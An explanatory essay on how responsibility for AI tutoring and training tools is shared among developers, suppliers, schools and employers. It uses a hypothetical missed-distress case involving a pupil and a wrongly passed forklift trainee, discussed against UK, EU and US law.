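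The duties of developers, platforms, institutions and educators should depend on their control, information and resources. This principle gives sensible answers in many cases, but one party doesn't always have all three. A school may control how long the software keeps conversations, while only the supplier knows that the same setting also deletes flagged conversations. The supplier should then have to warn the school, which should have to read the warning.

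A company could also avoid duties by giving up control or information. It might add thirty settings and declare schools responsible for them, or stop keeping logs and then truthfully say it has no information. The test should therefore include the control and information a party could reasonably have kept. Whoever chooses a default should also answer for it, because busy administrators will leave most defaults alone.

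### One missed sign of distress

In a hypothetical case, an English school uses a tutoring company whose remote tutors approve every AI message. One evening, a 14-year-old girl types, "forget it, no one will help me anyway." The AI drafts another question about fractions. The tutor, who has four chats open, approves it.

The company's classifier flags the girl's message and emails the school's safeguarding lead, who left in July. Nobody reads her inbox. Three weeks later the girl is in hospital after harming herself, and her parents ask what happened. The company has already deleted the conversation under a 14-day limit.

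| Failure | Who had control | Who had the information | Cheapest fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reply ignored her distress | The company, and the tutor for a few seconds | The classifier had flagged the message, and the tutor could see it | Show the flag to the tutor and block the draft |
| Nobody read the alert | The school | The school knew that the lead had left, and the company could have tracked whether anyone responded | Add a deputy, and phone the school if nobody responds |
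| The log was gone | Whoever chose the 14-day limit | The company knew that the conversation had raised a flag | Exempt flagged conversations from routine deletion |

The company bears most of the responsibility for the reply. Its software detected the girl's phrase, as England's standards expect, but still gave the tutor a draft about fractions instead of one directing the girl to human help. The tutor could also have noticed the phrase, and how much blame she deserves depends on her training and workload. The model developer bears little responsibility unless it promised that its model would handle such messages safely.

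The school is mainly to blame for the unread inbox. The company had confirmed the address before the product went live, in line with the standards, and the school forgot to update it. *Keeping Children Safe in Education* expects a safeguarding lead or deputy to be available during school hours in term time, so someone should have picked up the alert on Friday morning. But the company could have asked for a response and phoned the school when none came. The standards cover sending the alert on time, so a company could meet them even if nobody at the school read it.

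Because the log was deleted, the parents can't find out exactly what the AI wrote, and the tutor can't show how busy she was. The school should explain the 14-day retention period if it chose it after a clear warning, and the company should explain it if it was the company's default. Under the EU's product liability directive, a court can presume that a product was defective if the company fails to hand over relevant evidence the court has ordered it to disclose. This rule is less helpful if the company deleted the evidence long before anyone complained.

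The parents would probably claim first against the body that runs the school, since it owes pupils a duty of care and normally has insurance. They would still have to show that a prompt response would have prevented the harm. The school could then try to recover some of the money from the company, but a limit on liability in the contract might leave the school paying most of the compensation.

Dismissing the tutor would be the quickest response but would prevent very little, because the next alert would go to the same inbox and the company would delete the next conversation after 14 days.

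### Employers and trainees

An employer usually has more control over an AI training assistant than a school does, so it should also carry more of the responsibility. The employer chooses the software, sets the pass mark, employs the assessor, holds the logs and decides what happens to a trainee who fails.

Suppose an AI wrongly passes a trainee forklift driver on a safety test. An assessor with sixty results to check that afternoon confirms the pass, and the driver later injures a colleague. The assessor's name is on the certificate, but the employer decided how many results each assessor should check. Under the UK's Health and Safety at Work Act, employers must provide the training and supervision needed to keep employees safe, as far as is reasonably practicable, and buying a training product doesn't transfer that duty to the supplier.

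In most US states, workers' compensation insurance would pay the injured colleague whether or not anyone was at fault. In return, employees usually can't sue their employer for negligence, though they may be able to sue the software company. The colleague still wouldn't know why the AI passed an unsafe driver. To find out, someone has to keep the driver's answers, the AI's mark and the assessor's decision for at least as long as the certificate is valid.

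When the AI wrongly fails a trainee, the employer holds the evidence and may prefer not to reopen the decision. Under the EU AI Act, employers will have to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but this notice doesn't correct a wrong mark. A trainee needs to be able to see the marked answers and appeal to someone other than the assessor who signed them off. In a small firm, that person may have to come from outside, perhaps from the body that issues the certificate.
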